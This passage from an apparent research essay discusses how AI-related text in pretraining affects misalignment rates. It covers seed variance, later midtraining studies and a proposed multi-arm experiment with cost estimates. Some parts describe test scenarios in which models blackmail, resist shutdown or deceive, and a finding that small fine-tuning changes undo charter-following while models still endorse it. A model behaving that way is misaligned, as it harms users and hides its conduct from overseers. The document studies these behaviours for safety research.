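The study's error bars are small, at most about 2 points for the base models, but they measure variation across eight versions of the prompt given to the same model. They don't show how much the score would change if the researchers retrained that model with a different seed.

The researchers say that running several seeds per arm would have cost too much, so they used many prompts and checkpoints to compensate. They add that earlier work found training to be surprisingly stable. That work includes *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, changing only the seeds that set the initial weights and data order. With the originals, this gave ten runs per size.

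Average accuracy was consistent, except in two of the ten largest models, where the loss spiked during training. Individual answers were less stable. Two runs of the same model agreed at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores on tests of gender bias varied a lot, but Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that those tests are unreliable and that the models' biases differed less than the scores did. A misalignment test could have the same problem, and gender bias is closer to a disposition than accuracy on science questions is.

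Models trained with different seeds can disagree on individual answers without their overall rates differing much. If each answer varied independently, a rate based on 2,671 questions would vary by only about 1 point. The rate could vary more if a different seed shifts many answers in the same direction, for example by making the model slightly more inclined to treat "an AI" as a villain.

An average score can be stable across random seeds while the result on a particular test is not. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds to compare models with and without a warm-up on artificial sequences before normal pretraining. The warm-up raised the average benchmark score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher who used only one seed could have reported either a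 loss or a gain in grammar.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a run on three separate sets of data. The average score varied by 0.1 points, but scores on one common-sense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. This probably understates the full variation, since the three models shared the first 90% of their training.

Nobody seems to have measured how much misalignment rates vary between full pretraining runs. The closest figures come from fine-tuning. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy across five seeds had a variance of 12 to 18 on the least stable tasks, or a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4.3 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error researchers usually quote.

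Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. The 6-point effect of hostile text throughout training is barely larger than that, so it could easily be chance. The 14-point effect of filtering is 2.5 standard errors, and the 36-point effect of friendly text is more than 6. If the standard deviation were 8 points, the filtering effect would also be unconvincing, but the effect of friendly text would still be more than 3 standard errors.

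Testing existing models would be an inexpensive way to improve this estimate, because it requires no new training. Van der Wal and colleagues report that another team trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 210 billion tokens, each with a different seed, but had not released the checkpoints. Running the misalignment questions on those ten models would give a direct estimate at almost the right model size.

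### What later studies found

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of hostile documents, another on the same amount of friendly ones, and a third on neither. They then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, but no safety training.

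The models ranked in the expected order on the original two-option questions, with smaller gaps than before. The pattern disappeared on tests that were less like the training documents. The friendly and hostile models scored about the same on five of seven tests of chat behaviour. The friendly model did better on a blackmail scenario, and the hostile one did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks in which the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

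Both trained copies did at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment more salient, however the AIs in them behave. This would fit the 15-point drop that hostile and friendly text might both produce in *Alignment Pretraining*. But the third copy had no extra training stage, so 340 million tokens of well-written text on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, might have had the same effect. OpenAI's results also come from a single run per arm.

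Researchers at the University of Oxford report a more positive result for midtraining on documents about an AI constitution, a statement of the values a model should have. Models trained this way blackmailed less than a control model and did better on new safety questions. Some advantages did not last under pressure or when values conflicted. Including the material mattered more than how the researchers structured it.

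Later training can easily override the effect of such documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of ethical rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They trained a control group on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

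When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a test made up only of questions about models' values would have missed the change.

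The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In an experiment with another model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

Minder, Jiao and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in early results from 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens. They added moral commentary to 10% of the documents, putting the marker that opens an assistant's turn before each comment, and compared the models with baselines trained on the same underlying text. When post-training used the same marker, the commentary cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers by about 60%. When post-training used a different marker, the same pretrained model did slightly worse than its baseline.

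This experiment concerns moral commentary on harmful text in general, not stories about AI. But a researcher who used only the second marker would have concluded that the pretraining data made no difference.

The effects of AI-related text persist through some kinds of further training. After post-training, *Alignment Pretraining* trained its models on about 730 million more tokens of Python problems and multiple-choice questions, and they largely kept their misalignment rates. But all four main models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and friendly text gave no consistent protection. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which used an artificial world with invented data, also found that the pretraining mixture had little effect on how widely misalignment spread after harmful fine-tuning.

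### Arms that separate the explanations

A study that changes several things at once can show that the combination works, but not which change is responsible. For example, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering, rewriting and labelling unsafe web text and adding examples of refusals together reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4%.

Even a comparison of two kinds of added text can have this problem. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the hostile documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and compared it with a model trained on descriptions of ill-intentioned AI users. The paper acknowledges that the two sets of documents also differed in genre, scenario and the model that wrote them, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single factor.

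A decisive study would reserve the same small part of the training data in every arm, say 1% of the tokens, and change only what goes there. All the arms would give up the same web documents to make room:

| Arm | Text in the reserved 1% | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | The original documents | | |
| Placebo | Machine-written text about another subject, such as bridges | Web | Replacing web text with machine-written text |
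| Neutral | Machine-written text about AI without moral choices | Placebo | AI as a subject |
| Friendly | AIs that accept shutdown and tell the truth | Neutral | Dilemmas in which AIs behave well |
| Hostile | AIs that resist shutdown and deceive, in the same situations | Friendly | The conduct of the AIs |

The difference between hostile text and web text combines several effects, which can offset one another. If the rates of bad behaviour were 40% for web text, 37% for the placebo, 35% for neutral text, 25% for friendly text and 38% for hostile text, a researcher who compared only hostile text with web text would conclude that hostile text slightly improves behaviour. The full set of arms would show that bad conduct in the stories adds 13 points compared with good conduct, and that other features of the added text hide this effect in the two-arm comparison.

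*Propensities Please* (2026) provides a precedent for the neutral arm. It used a control corpus about AI infrastructure that did not mention honesty or evaluations, trained three models on it and averaged the results.

The placebo has to match the other texts in style and quality. One model should write all four, with the same formats, lengths and instructions except for the subject. Researchers could then check that human readers rate the samples as equally well written and that a small model predicts them with equal accuracy.

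The placebo's subject also matters, because text about people facing moral choices could itself affect behaviour, as *Story Imprinting* found for stories about helpful and dismissive people. Such stories would still be useful in an extra arm of the study, where the hostile documents are rewritten with human characters to test whether a model learns to blackmail only from stories about AIs or from stories about anyone.

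Training on machine-written documents also can't show what ordinary web text does. To test that, researchers could add another pair of arms. One would remove human-written documents that show AIs behaving badly, and the other would remove an equal number of other documents with the same formats and general topics. Researchers should replace the removed documents with the same new ones in both arms, to avoid the repetition in *Alignment Pretraining*.

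The study should spread the main documents through all of training, because that is where such text appears when released models are trained. Runs in which these documents make up 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the training data would show whether the effect grows steadily or levels off. A few extra runs with the text at the end would show whether timing reverses the result.

Each base model should then go through two post-training recipes. One could use only supervised fine-tuning on conversations that don't discuss AI, and the other could add safety examples, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. If hostile text affects behaviour after the first recipe but not the second, averaging the results would hide that difference.

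People who have not seen the training documents should write the behavioural tests, and the people scoring the answers should not know which arm a model belongs to. The study also needs the same precautions as comparisons of released models, such as including tasks with tools, checking that models understand each scenario and fixing the main analysis in advance.

### How many runs it would take

Let s be the standard deviation of the misalignment rate between seeds, and d the gap between two arms that the study should be able to detect. With n runs in each arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

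s × √(2/n)

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16(s/d)²

If s is 4 points, a 6-point effect needs 16 × (4/6)², or about 7 runs per arm. A 36-point effect needs only 0.2 by the formula, so two runs per arm would do. Here are the formula's results for other cases:

| Gap to detect | s = 2 points | s = 4 points | s = 8 points |
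|---|---|---|---|
| 36 points | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 14 points | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| 6 points | 1.8 | 7.1 | 28 |
| 3 points | 7.1 | 28 | 114 |

These numbers are slightly too low for small studies because the researchers have to estimate s from the same few runs. After correcting for this, when s is 4, detecting the 6-point effect takes 8 runs per arm and detecting the 14-point effect takes 3.

Adding test questions can't replace adding training runs, because a longer test reduces the error in each model's score but not the variation between models.

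Researchers could reduce the number of runs by using the same set of seeds in every arm. If scores from runs with the same seed correlate at r across arms, the number needed falls to about 16(1 − r)(s/d)², which halves it when r is 0.5. Small changes in data can make two runs with the same seed diverge, so r might be close to zero, but reusing seeds takes no extra compute.

### What it would cost

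*Alignment Pretraining* puts a full run at about 20,000 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, or $35,000 at $1.75 per hour. Since compute rises with parameters times tokens, we can estimate the cost of a smaller run. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, it is

20,000 × (1 × 100) / (6.9 × 550) ≈ 530 hours

That is about $930. A reasonable plan would start with models of this size, test all three doses of the four machine-written texts, and include one web arm, which makes 13 conditions. It would then run the five main arms at the 1% dose on larger models. With eight seeds for each condition, the bill looks like this:

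| Model and training length | Runs | Hours per run | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 104 | 530 | 55,000 | $96,000 |
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 40 | 3,160 | 126,000 | $221,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 40 | 20,000 | 800,000 | $1.4 million |

The total is about 980,000 hours and $1.7 million, excluding the cost of staff, document writing, failed runs and the extra arms. A second round of supervised fine-tuning like the one in *Alignment Pretraining* would add less than 1% to the cost of each large model, because it uses about 4 billion tokens. Extensive reinforcement learning could cost much more.

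*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* calls controlled comparisons of this kind computationally prohibitive at a statistically meaningful scale. That is probably true for most university groups at the largest size. But the first stage costs less than three of the runs in *Alignment Pretraining*, so it isn't prohibitive. A cheaper version of the last stage, with three seeds per arm, would cost about $525,000 and could still detect gaps of about 12 points if s is 4.

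But the small models can't replace the large ones. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining changed the behaviour of larger models but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose they tried. A null result at 1 billion parameters might therefore mean only that the model is too weak to connect the stories with the test. The first stage would be most useful for estimating s, checking the placebo and finding tests that small models can follow.

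An even cheaper experiment could start immediately, because *Alignment Pretraining* released its models. Its extra stage at the end of training used only 1 billion tokens, half from new documents and half repeated from midtraining. By the same arithmetic, one such stage takes about 36 hours and costs $64, so running all five arms with eight seeds each would cost roughly $2,600. The experiment would show whether neutral or placebo text also lowers the baseline's misalignment rate, though only for text added at the very end of training.

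The full study would measure how much the AI-related text changes the misalignment rate, which a comparison of released models does not. Take the earlier example, in which model A has a misalignment rate of 30% and model B 18%. Suppose that 0.3% of A's training text shows AIs behaving badly, compared with 0.1% of B's, and that in controlled runs with a recipe like B's, raising the share from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 1 percentage point to the misalignment rate, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2. The text would then explain at most about 2 of the 12 points between the models. If the increase added 10 points instead, the text would explain most of the gap.
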